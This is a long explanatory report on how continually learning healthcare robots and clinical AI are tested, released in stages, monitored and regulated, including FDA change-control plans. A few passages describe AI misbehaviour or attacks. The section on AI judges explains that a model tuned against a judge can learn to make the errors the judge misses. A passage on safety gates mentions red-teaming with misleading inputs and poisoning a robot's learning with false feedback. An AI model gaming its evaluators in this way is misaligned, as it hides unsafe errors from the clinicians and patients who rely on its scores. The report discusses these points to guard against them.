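Comparing each update with the first version prevents this. Update 1 still passes, but update 2 fails because it is worse than the original on both measures. However, this policy doesn't protect improvements the robot has made since the first version. If the first version scored 0.70 and the current one scores 0.90, an update that scores 0.71 passes, and patients lose almost all of the improvement. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions blocks both kinds of decline.

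Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times with realistic measurement error. The table shows sensitivity at the end of two scenarios. For a third, in which the developer retrained an initially poor model on more and more data, it shows the average sensitivity over the whole run.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Growing data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
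| Accept everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with all earlier versions, with a limit on errors | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Only the last policy did well in both scenarios with bad updates. But accepting every update was best when nearly all of them were good, so the right amount of caution depends on how often a maker's updates are harmful. Nobody has published that rate for learning robots.

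### An error budget, and what it costs

The last row includes a "limit on errors" because repeated testing eventually approves a bad update by chance. If a developer submits 15 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, an average of 0.75 will be wrongly approved. Feng and colleagues count an approval as wrong if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Their policy keeps the expected number of wrong approvals at or below 0.2 within any window of 15 rounds.

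The policy treats the 0.2 as a budget. Each test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With an endless window, the budget would never recover, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing. A variant rewards developers for progress by adding to the budget whenever a version proves better than the best one so far.

The drawback is slower approval of good updates. If the policy splits its error budget evenly over 15 tests, it allows each bad update only a 1.3% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Each test then needs about 50% more patients to keep the same 80% chance of recognising a given improvement. In the growing-data scenario, the policy approved 2.2 updates on average, compared with 3.5 when the developer had only to beat the latest version. The delay made little difference in the end, because the developer kept improving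 the model until the gain was large enough to detect easily.

The guarantee also depends on the patients and the clinic staying roughly the same. In another simulation, every proposed update was worse on average than the current version but better at certain times, as a model might be if it suited summer patients but not winter ones. The policy approved some of these updates because data from the past few months didn't show which version would be better next. Sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original version. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is stable before relying on the policy, which is hard for a maker that is updating mainly because its patients have changed.

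They also exclude treatment software that regulators judge by patients' outcomes, so their study doesn't cover the arm robot. For long-running systems, they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

A full review should include a direct comparison between the updated robot and the original version. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which is about AI agents that modify themselves, explains why this can be more informative than adding up the results of each update. If ten updates each show a gain of 2 points, give or take 3, each could actually be a loss of 1 point, so together they guarantee only that the robot has lost no more than 10 points. If a direct comparison shows a gain of 20 points, give or take 5, the robot has gained at least 15. To make this comparison, the maker has to keep the original version working, which is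 harder for a robot whose motors and sensors have changed than for software alone.

### Did the robot improve, or did the test get easier?

A maker that tests every version on fresh patients can't always tell whether the version or the patients caused a change in the score. Burgon and colleagues at the FDA propose three measurements to separate these causes. They write S(M|D) for the score of model M on test data D. If Mₙ is the new model, Mₙ₋₁ the previous one, and Dₙ and Dₙ₋₁ their test sets, then:

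- learning = S(Mₙ|Dₙ) − S(Mₙ₋₁|Dₙ)
- potential = S(Mₙ₋₁|Dₙ₋₁) − S(Mₙ₋₁|Dₙ)
- retention = Σ wᵥ × S(Mₙ|Dᵥ), summed over all earlier test sets Dᵥ

*Learning* is how much better the new model scores than the old one on the same new patients. *Potential* is how much the old model's score drops on the new patients, which is the loss an update could try to recover. Learning minus potential is the change in the headline score. *Retention* is an average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with less weight on older sets.

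In a made-up example, the headline score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in two different ways:

| | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier patients | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Better model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The update in the top row did not improve the score, because the old model would also have scored 0.8. A maker that reported only the headline scores could present the two updates as equally successful.

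Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on software that detects disease in chest X-rays. They created an initial model and four updates, each with 1,050 training patients and 300 test patients, and repeated each experiment 25 times. The populations differed in where the images came from and which type of X-ray equipment produced them.

In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Learning closely followed potential, and both the score and retention stayed fairly steady, so the model was adapting without forgetting much. In the second, the researchers repeated this shift but froze every layer of the network except the last, and the score declined. Retention held up but learning never reached potential, which showed that the decline came from a failure to adapt rather than from forgetting.

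The third experiment moved through three populations in the same number of steps. The score was highest at the second update, but much of that was due to easier test data, since potential was at its lowest. When a new population arrived at the next update, the score fell but retention rose. The score alone would have made the third update look like a setback after a strong second one.

The weights in the retention formula need care when it is used for a healthcare robot. In the standard version, each step back in time multiplies a test set's weight by about 0.61, so the oldest of three earlier sets gets 19% of the weight. If the robot's score on that set halved from 0.8 to 0.4 and the others stayed at 0.8, retention would fall only to about 0.73. A maker whose oldest set contains most of its patients with spasms should report the score on that set separately. The maker or the regulator must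 also decide how much loss is too much, because these measurements don't set a limit.

### Using the same test twice

New test patients are expensive, especially those with rare conditions, so developers are tempted to reuse earlier ones. Reuse is risky because developers learn something about those particular patients from each result.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test patients. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and made further changes in the same direction after each pass. At least one inferior version passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk) had improved by at least 0.02 according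 to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is therefore not enough, but it makes the problem manageable. The developer's next proposal may depend on each answer, so a sequence of 15 tests can branch into 32,767 possible tests. A simple correction divides the permitted error among all of them, which makes passing very hard. Feng and colleagues developed better methods, which transfer the error allowance to later tests after each approval and account for the similarity between successive versions. The most successful method also requires the developer to write down in advance how it expects to update the model. With 800 test patients and 15 tests, this method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under the simple correction.

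Choosing the best of many candidates causes a related problem, because part of the winner's score is usually luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) checked accepted updates against data that had not been used to choose them. When developers had picked and judged updates on the same data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, the figure was 20%. False improvements were most common among small gains, making up 38% to 64% of the updates that had appeared to add half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that had appeared to add more than 2 points.

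Sunaryono's remedy splits the data into three parts, uses two to choose an update and the third to test it, and then rotates the parts. An update passes only if the low end of its estimated gain is above half a point. This margin is a minimum gain, unlike Feng, Emerson and Simon's margin, which is a permitted loss. The rule cut false improvements to at most 1.7%, and to none on the clinical tasks, but it accepted only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the laxer rule had accepted. Setting some patients aside for the final test prevented false improvements almost as well but approved fewer good updates. The clinical tasks came from only six sources, too few to show that the benefit would extend to other sources.

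### Updates that come with a guarantee

Makers can also restrict what an update can change, so that they can prove in advance how much harm it could do. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that leaves the original model in place and adjusts its predictions with a formula that has only a few parameters. The formula starts with the original predictions and moves away from them as evidence accumulates. In the main tests, the researchers set the formula so that its average error could not exceed the unchanged model's by more than 5% of the initial error, however the patients changed.

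One study replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020 to predict a chronic lung disease. On a miscalibration index where zero is ideal, the frozen model averaged 1.53 and the adjusted model 0.45. When the adjustment also drew on a second model that the researchers kept retraining, AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.925.

The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so it allows stretches of poor predictions. When the researchers deliberately made the second model deteriorate, the adjusted predictions got worse before they recovered. If a robot's injury alarm became unreliable for that long, patients could suffer a lot of harm. The guarantee also doesn't cover each group of patients separately unless each group has its own formula, and it weakens as the number of parameters grows. The method could suit the arm robot's estimate of injury risk, which can be adjusted with a few numbers,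 but not a network with a million weights.

### Why old recordings can't fully test a new policy

The tests described so far are for prediction models, which a maker can run on last year's patients to compare the predictions with what happened. A robot's actions, however, change what happens next, and its records only contain results for the actions it took. If the old policy gave 6 newtons of help and the new one would have given 12, the arm would have been somewhere else from then on, so the rest of the recording doesn't apply to the new policy.

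Even a small change of policy leaves few recorded sessions that match the new policy throughout. Suppose the new version agrees with the old one on 99% of actions, and a session has 400 actions. If the disagreements are scattered at random, the chance that a whole session contains none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Only about 90 of a year's 5,000 recorded sessions would then show how a full session goes under the new policy, and in all of them the update would have made no difference. Even if all 90 were harmless, they couldn't rule out a 1 in 30 risk of harm per session.

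Recordings are still useful for testing parts of the robot. Engineers can check whether the new version recognises recorded spasms and whether it commands forces outside the safety envelope. They can also find the moments where its output differs most from the old version's, so that a therapist can review them. Running the new version alongside the old one without letting it act (shadow mode) provides fresher data, but it still doesn't show how a patient would respond to the new version's actions. To test that, the maker needs something that reacts to what the new version does.

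### Simulated operating rooms

A simulator can respond to a robot's actions without anyone getting hurt. At a conference in November 2026, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University showed a humanoid robot clearing away bottles and other objects left after an operation. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that his team first tried many variations of the task in a digital copy of an operating room. They then ran a selected version of the software on a real robot in a mock operating room, where they could see what the simulation had missed.

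*TwinOR* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the same university build such copies. Someone films the empty room for about 20 minutes with a handheld camera, and a computer takes 40 to 50 hours to turn the film into a three-dimensional model. During an operation, four pairs of cameras on the walls track the staff and the large equipment, and the software adds their movements to the model.

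The copies are accurate enough for testing robot navigation. Surfaces were off by about 1.4 centimetres in one room and 2.3 in another, and people's joints by 3.5 centimetres. Large equipment was off by about 9 centimetres, though the team checked only ten scenes. When a simulated humanoid robot followed a 27-metre path around the operating table, standard navigation software estimated the robot's position to within about 12 centimetres, an error typical of real indoor tests.

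An error of 9 centimetres matters little for a robot that keeps a metre away from everything, but a copy with that error would be useless for testing a robot that holds an instrument. The copies also leave out small instruments, jointed tools and soft tissue. For the arm robot, the muscle's reaction to a push matters most, and a model of the room doesn't include it. An artificial arm that imitates a spastic elbow, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, would be a better test, although it can't report pain or become discouraged.

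The simulated people in these tests also respond less than real people do. The staff repeated their recorded movements and the simulated robot followed a fixed path, so the tests could not show how the robot might affect people, for example by making a nurse step aside or trip.

A simulator can run many more sessions than a clinic can. The arm robot's maker could run 30,000 simulated sessions overnight and put the old and new versions through the same ones, so neither version would get easier patients. But the 3/n rule would then give an upper limit only on the risk in the simulator. If one real session in 1,000 involves something that the simulator leaves out, such as a cuff slipping on sweaty skin, no number of harmless simulated sessions can show that the real risk is below 1 in 1,000.

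Reusing test data is a danger here too. The Johns Hopkins team wants to use its simulated copies for both training and evaluation, but a policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's peculiarities. The maker should therefore keep some simulated rooms and patients out of training, and tell the developers only whether an update passed or failed when tested on them.

Unberath pointed out that a robot that chooses its own next move needs testing across the range of anatomy, situations and rooms it may meet, whereas engineers can judge a machine that carries out a fixed plan largely by its accuracy. Health Data Management adds that a hospital would need evidence about different shifts, rooms and staff, and about what the robot does when it gets stuck. Simulation can supply part of this evidence cheaply. It can probably screen out many bad updates before they reach a mock room,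 but it can't show that the updates that pass are safe for patients.

A maker can at least check how far it can trust its simulator. Before each release, it could record the simulator's prediction of something common, such as how often the robot will have to stop during a session, and later compare that prediction with clinics' records. If the simulator predicted 2 stops in every 100 sessions and the clinics counted 6, the maker should correct the simulator before using it to approve another version.

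## How do staged release and monitoring work, and what do they miss?

A new version that has passed every test can still fail in a real clinic, so a careful maker introduces it gradually. In a *staged release*, a few patients or sites get the new version first, and the maker widens its use only if the results meet criteria it chose in advance. If they don't, the maker restores the old version (a *rollback*).

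Suppose 100 clinics use version 7 of the arm robot, and therapists stop it in about 2 of every 100 sessions. Version 8 has passed its tests in a simulator and on an artificial arm. With invented numbers, a release plan might look like this:

| Stage | Question | Go on if | Go back to version 7 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: 500 sessions at one clinic | Does version 8 work with real equipment and live data? | Every command arrives in time, and a therapist finds nothing dangerous in the 50 largest disagreements with version 7 | Not needed, because version 7 still controls the motor |
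| Supervised use: 10 patients, 240 sessions | How do patients respond to it? | It injures nobody, and therapists stop it at most 10 times | It injures anyone, or therapists stop it an 11th time |
| Wider release: 10 clinics, 3,000 sessions | Does it work with other staff, patients and machines? | Stops and unaided reaches are no worse than at the other 90 clinics, within a set margin | It seriously injures anyone, or stops triple at any clinic |
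| Full release: 100 clinics | Does it stay safe as conditions change? | Monitoring continues until version 9 | A review confirms a drift alarm or links a serious injury to the update |

### What shadow mode can catch

In shadow mode, version 8 receives the live sensor readings and computes commands, but version 7 moves the arm. Hospitals test prediction software the same way and usually call this a *silent trial*.

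*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. The researchers then tested it in a silent trial, running it on 523 kidneys at a Toronto children's hospital without showing clinicians the predictions. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because it predicted surgery for every kidney.

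The new patients were younger, and the obstructed kidney was more often on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining, the model's AUROC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys, though it still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

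A robot could malfunction if a clinic's camera compressed images differently, and shadow mode, also called a silent trial, would reveal the fault before the robot touched anyone. Yet the way silent trials are run varies widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, notes that no formal guidance exists for them. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the researcher leading an international project to write such guidance says she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

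### Why it reveals less about a robot

Kwong's team could check each of the silent model's predictions against the surgeons' later decision, which the model had not influenced. A robot's commands can't be checked this way in a silent trial, because the patient never feels their effects.

A shadow-mode log can even overstate the force a new version would apply. Suppose a patient's arm needs 6 newtons more than the patient can supply. Version 7 gives 2 newtons per centimetre of lag, so the arm settles 3 centimetres behind its path. Version 8 gives 4 newtons per centimetre, so in shadow mode it receives the same 3-centimetre lag and logs a command for 12 newtons. If version 8 controlled the motor, the arm would settle 1.5 centimetres behind and the force would be 6 newtons, half the logged figure.

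The log also can't show whether the patient would try less hard if the arm were kept closer to its path, or whether the firmer push would set off a spasm. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends combining silent trials with *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's results from records of the old one. But few of the arm robot's recorded sessions would match what the new policy would do from start to finish.

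### The first patients

Version 8 therefore has to treat somebody before anyone knows how patients respond to it. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this stage for a system that had learned to plan diabetes treatment. After a simulation phase, specialists at the bedside reviewed its plans for 20 patients and decided which ones to use. At the first review, they found about 70% of the plans acceptable. Their ratings were as good or better at a second review at least two weeks later, though they may have become used to the system.

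A therapist supervising the arm robot can only react to a push that has already begun, whereas a doctor can read a treatment plan before anyone gives the drug. The therapist also may not recognise a bad push. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), from a surgical newsletter, summarises an experiment in which 19 surgeons saw AI suggestions for where to cut. They accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 43 of the 71 incorrect ones. If therapists caught bad pushes at the rate these surgeons rejected incorrect suggestions, four stops would mean that about ten bad pushes had occurred. The maker should also have therapists review a random sample of the sessions that nobody stopped.

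A robot's freedom at this stage should depend on what happens when it fails. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that the robot must be competent, the possible harm must have a limit, and staff must be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects. The arm robot meets these criteria fairly well, since a therapist can stop it and a sore shoulder usually heals. A robot that lifts patients out of bed does badly, because nobody can stop a fall once it starts. Liu and Liu would restrict, redesign or refuse a robot that fails these criteria, but they acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice.

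### Wider release, and going back

Staged release can't prevent the first injury from a faulty update, but it limits how many follow. Suppose version 8 injures a patient in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. There is a 79% chance that the 240 sessions of the supervised stage would pass without an injury. At ten clinics, with 200 sessions a day between them, the robot would then injure somebody about once a week. If the maker needs a week to receive the report and act on it, about one more patient would be injured in that time. If all 100 clinics had switched at once, about ten more would be injured in that week.

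A wider release also brings conditions that the first clinic didn't have. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on old records and then failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

Rolling back an update is harder than reinstalling the old software. Suppose version 8 has spent three weeks adjusting each patient's assistance setting. Nobody has tested version 7 with those new settings. The settings saved before the update are three weeks out of date, and some patients will have grown stronger since then. The maker needs to save both sets of settings and have a therapist check each patient's setting after a rollback. It should also rehearse the rollback before the release, when a failure would be harmless.

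A six-gate framework published in *npj Health Systems* in 2026 places safety checks throughout the working life of healthcare robots that use foundation models. According to Nandi, it requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. It also calls for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and audio. If a robot keeps learning, testers would have to repeat these attacks on every version, because an update could undo an earlier fix. Access controls matter for the training data too, because someone could deliberately corrupt a robot's learning with false feedback.

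### Trials of a system that keeps changing

A clinical trial normally tests one fixed treatment. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose trials in which the AI keeps learning, mainly for systems built on large language models. The treatment tested in a *dynamic deployment* is the model together with its users, its interface and the mechanism that updates it. Researchers monitor patients' outcomes throughout, and the system changes in response. They can still compare it with a control group.

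Staged release and monitoring have a precedent in a design that early drug trials have used for more than 30 years. After each patient's result, a statistical model updates the recommended dose for the next patient. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because retraining a robot changes the treatment itself. In a drug trial, a 20-milligram dose is the same treatment in March and June, so evidence about it accumulates.

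Suppose a six-month trial of the arm robot includes six monthly versions. Compared with ordinary therapy, they change patients' average recovery scores by +4, +3, +2, +1, 0 and −1 points. The average benefit across the trial is 1.5 points, although the last version does harm. Researchers should therefore report each version separately, against control patients from the same month, but each comparison then has only a sixth of the patients. Such a trial provides better evidence about the updating method than about any one version.

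Rosenthal and colleagues write that the risks of continual learning might outweigh its benefits in surgical robotics and fully autonomous systems. Their reasons for caution apply to any robot that can injure somebody faster than a person can step in. For such robots, it seems wiser to run the trial on a series of frozen versions.

### What the robot should record

For every action, the arm robot's log should record the time, the sensor readings, the patient's settings, the command the policy produced, the command that reached the motor and the software version. It should also record each stop and complaint.

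The version number is easy to leave out of the records, and it is hard to reconstruct later. In a month of 20 working days, the 100 clinics hold 40,000 sessions, 4,000 of them with version 8 and the rest with version 7. Suppose therapists stop version 7 in 2% of sessions and version 8 in 6%. If the records omit the version number, the maker sees only 960 stops in 40,000 sessions, or 2.4%, which looks slightly worse than usual. It can't see that therapists stop version 8 three times as often as version 7.

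Recovery is harder to monitor because the results arrive late. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, call this delay "ground truth lag" and conclude that reassessment has to happen in stages instead of continuously. If the arm robot's outcome takes three months to measure, about 5,200 patients will have started treatment across the 100 clinics before the first result for version 8 arrives. If the maker releases a version every month, those patients will have trained with several versions, and even a perfect log can't show which one helped them.

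Until then, monitors have to use faster signals. Guan and colleagues describe methods that compare a model's recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period, without needing outcomes. A rise in the arm robot's average force would show that something had changed, but not whether patients were worse off. A planned update will also change the outputs, so the maker has to set a new baseline. It should also keep the original, or a slow decline over many versions could go unnoticed.

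### Late alarms and false alarms

A drift alarm has to tell a real change from ordinary variation. One common method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from normal until they amount to something. Suppose a clinic calculates each day's average arm lag and expresses its distance above normal as z, where 1 is a typical day's variation. The running total is then

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − 0.5),

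and the alarm sounds when S passes a chosen limit. On normal days the −0.5 keeps pulling the total back to zero. If the lag rises by one unit and stays there, the total grows by about half a unit a day.

The table gives the average performance of one chart, assuming that days are independent and vary in the usual bell-shaped way.

| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise of one unit |
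|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 days | 4.4 days |
| 3 | 118 days | 6.4 days |
| 4 | 335 days | 8.4 days |
| 5 | 930 days | 10.4 days |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days but cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds, which matters more with many clinics. With 100 charts and a limit of 4, the maker would get a false alarm about every three working days, and staff might start to ignore alarms. Small changes also take much longer to detect. With a limit of 4, a rise of half a unit takes about 27 days.

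The chart can work for detecting slow drift, but a serious injury should trigger an immediate review. Someone also has to respond to the alarms. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### When the evaluation changes the system

A companion robot may hold more conversations than nurses could read, so its maker might use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) explains that once a team uses the grades to choose a version or train a model, the judge influences patients' care, and the system may start making more of the errors the judge overlooks.

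Monitoring may miss an omission, such as when software that writes notes of medical visits leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. In one study, eight designs of AI judge did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a missing fact. If the team keeps whichever version of the software scores highest, such omissions may persist or spread while the scores improve.

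High agreement with clinicians can hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, and the judge passes all five and fails five safe ones. It agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the 100 notes but catches none of the unsafe ones.

The judge can also drift. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. On a monitoring chart, this would look like a sudden, large drop in quality. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, since any change in those grades would show that the judge has changed. Clinicians should also review fresh cases at random, and people who had no part in choosing the new version should test it on cases its developers have never used.

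Their evidence comes from written text, and several of their main claims rest on preprints. But the arm robot could have a similar problem even without an AI judge. If the maker always keeps the version that therapists stop least often, it will favour versions whose mistakes are hard to notice.

### Staff who have learned the old version

People learn when not to trust a machine by working with it. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who informally test new AI tools, working out where a tool is good enough and where it raises too many alarms. An update to the tool can suddenly make this knowledge wrong.

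In 2019, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects people who rely on its advice. Online workers repeatedly decided whether to accept a simulated AI's advice, and learned which cases it got wrong. An update then made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where the workers had learned to trust it, and the workers and the AI together performed worse.

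The arm robot could do the same. Suppose version 7 detects 90 of every 100 spasms and the ten it misses are all in the wrist. Therapists who know this watch the wrist and catch nine of the ten, so one spasm goes unnoticed. Version 8 detects 94, including every wrist spasm, but misses six in the shoulder. The therapists are still watching the wrist and catch only one of the six. Five spasms now go unnoticed instead of one, even though the robot itself detects more.

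Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, it is 84 out of 90, or 93%. They also showed that developers can penalise new errors during training, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In 2023, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues extended the idea to models that rank patients by risk. Using intensive-care records, they trained updates that kept more of the old model's correct rankings without performing worse overall. They did not test whether clinicians then made better decisions.

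A maker could report compatibility alongside accuracy and tell therapists where the new version makes different mistakes. The robot should also display its version number, especially during a staged release, when a therapist may use version 7 at one clinic and version 8 at another. After a rollback, staff need to be told again how the mistakes differ, because they may have adjusted to version 8.

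### What incident reports can prove

Without good logs, incident reports may be the only evidence about an update. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, shows how little such reports can establish. It covers TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when the company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. This was an ordinary product update, and nothing in the investigation suggests that TruDi learned from patients.

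The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 afterwards. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

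Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which would justify an urgent investigation. But if surgeons were using the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity or lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. Among 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, Reuters found only 115 that mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

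The reports don't show that the update was safe either, since surgeons may not have recognised or reported every error. To find out whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version, whether the AI features were on, and what the system displayed just before each injury.

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors, giving hospitals another place to report them (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports would be much more useful for judging updates if each one included the software version and makers published how often clinics had used that version.

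## What do regulators allow?

In the United States, a maker could ask regulators to approve a plan for retraining the arm robot every night, without a new application for each version. European Union law could allow the same arrangement, but it doesn't specify how detailed the plan would have to be. In China, the robot's model would have to stay unchanged while the robot treated patients.

To compare the rules, suppose the maker pools each day's sessions from 100 clinics, retrains the network overnight, runs an automated test and sends out the new version before morning. Suppose too that the robot is a medical device that needs authorisation before sale.

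### Approving changes in advance

US makers generally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the arm robot, that could mean 250 applications a year. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. The maker would submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) describing the changes and how it would test each one.

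The 2019 paper covered software that is a medical device by itself, such as a program that reads scans, but plans can now also cover software built into a robot. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application if the device keeps its intended use. The arm robot's maker could use a plan to improve how the robot treats stroke patients, but not to start treating children with cerebral palsy.

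Section 515C also gives some protection against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has been changing under a plan, the new maker has to compare its product with the version before those changes. A competitor to the arm robot therefore couldn't qualify by matching a version that had declined over 200 nights. This protection ends if the FDA later clears the changed version separately.

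### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The right-hand column shows what the arm robot's maker might write for each part, using invented figures.

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry for the arm robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it happens, whether it is automatic and whether every device gets it | Every night, software retrains the network on the day's sessions. All clinics get the same version. The sensors, the type of patient and the safety envelope stay the same. |
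| Modification protocol | How the maker will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Release a version only if it detects at least 90% of recorded spasms and passes on the artificial arm. Otherwise keep the old one. |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Retraining may erase rare skills, so the training data always include old recordings of spasms. |

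The maker then has to follow the plan. If it released a version that missed a pass mark, the robot would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan. Its model is locked in use. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Together, the two checks help guard against bio-creep without giving up recent gains.

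### Updates every night, or different ones for each clinic

The 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". But the agency promises only to consider plans for such changes, and notes that these plans are more complex. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what can change automatically and discuss their plans with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

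Updates may also differ between clinics or patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify the difference. Giving each of the 100 clinics its own network, instead of one shared version, would increase the number of versions the arm robot's maker has to test and document from 250 a year to 25,000.

Even 250 versions a year may be too many. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites. If every version needed 100 new test patients, the maker would need 25,000 a year, but the 100 clinics together treat only about 20,800. The maker would have to reuse test patients, with the statistical precautions described earlier.

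The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Meeting this recommendation is hard for a network with a million weights but easy for the assistance setting k. A setting like k may not need a plan, because the FDA could review the rule for adjusting it as part of the original device, as it did with the iLet insulin pump.

### Few devices have a plan

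*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan.

The researchers also checked whether the plans publicly reported four recommended elements. They found that 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). In total, 72% of the plans reported all four. For the other 28%, a hospital would lack some of the information it needs to judge the next update.

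Eglovitch doesn't say whether any of the 43 devices was a robot. None of the six worked examples in the FDA's 2024 guidance is a robot, although one is software for ventilator settings. A device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn continually. Fibresolve, for example, has a plan, but its model is locked.

It is unclear why so few makers use plans. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified. Perhaps many makers don't expect to change their products often enough to make a plan worthwhile.

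### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

Robots that talk through a language model are harder to test before sale because nobody can check every answer they might give. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such systems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates risk on two axes. The first is whether the software gives information, directs somebody towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision or acts alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if its output were wrong. A robot that explains an exercise while a therapist watches would rate low on both axes, while one that decides by itself when a dizzy patient should stand up would rate high on both.

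Learning could raise a robot's rating after its review. For example, a robot that used to describe exercises might learn to tell patients which one to do. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require, or how the scheme fits the three existing classes of medical device.

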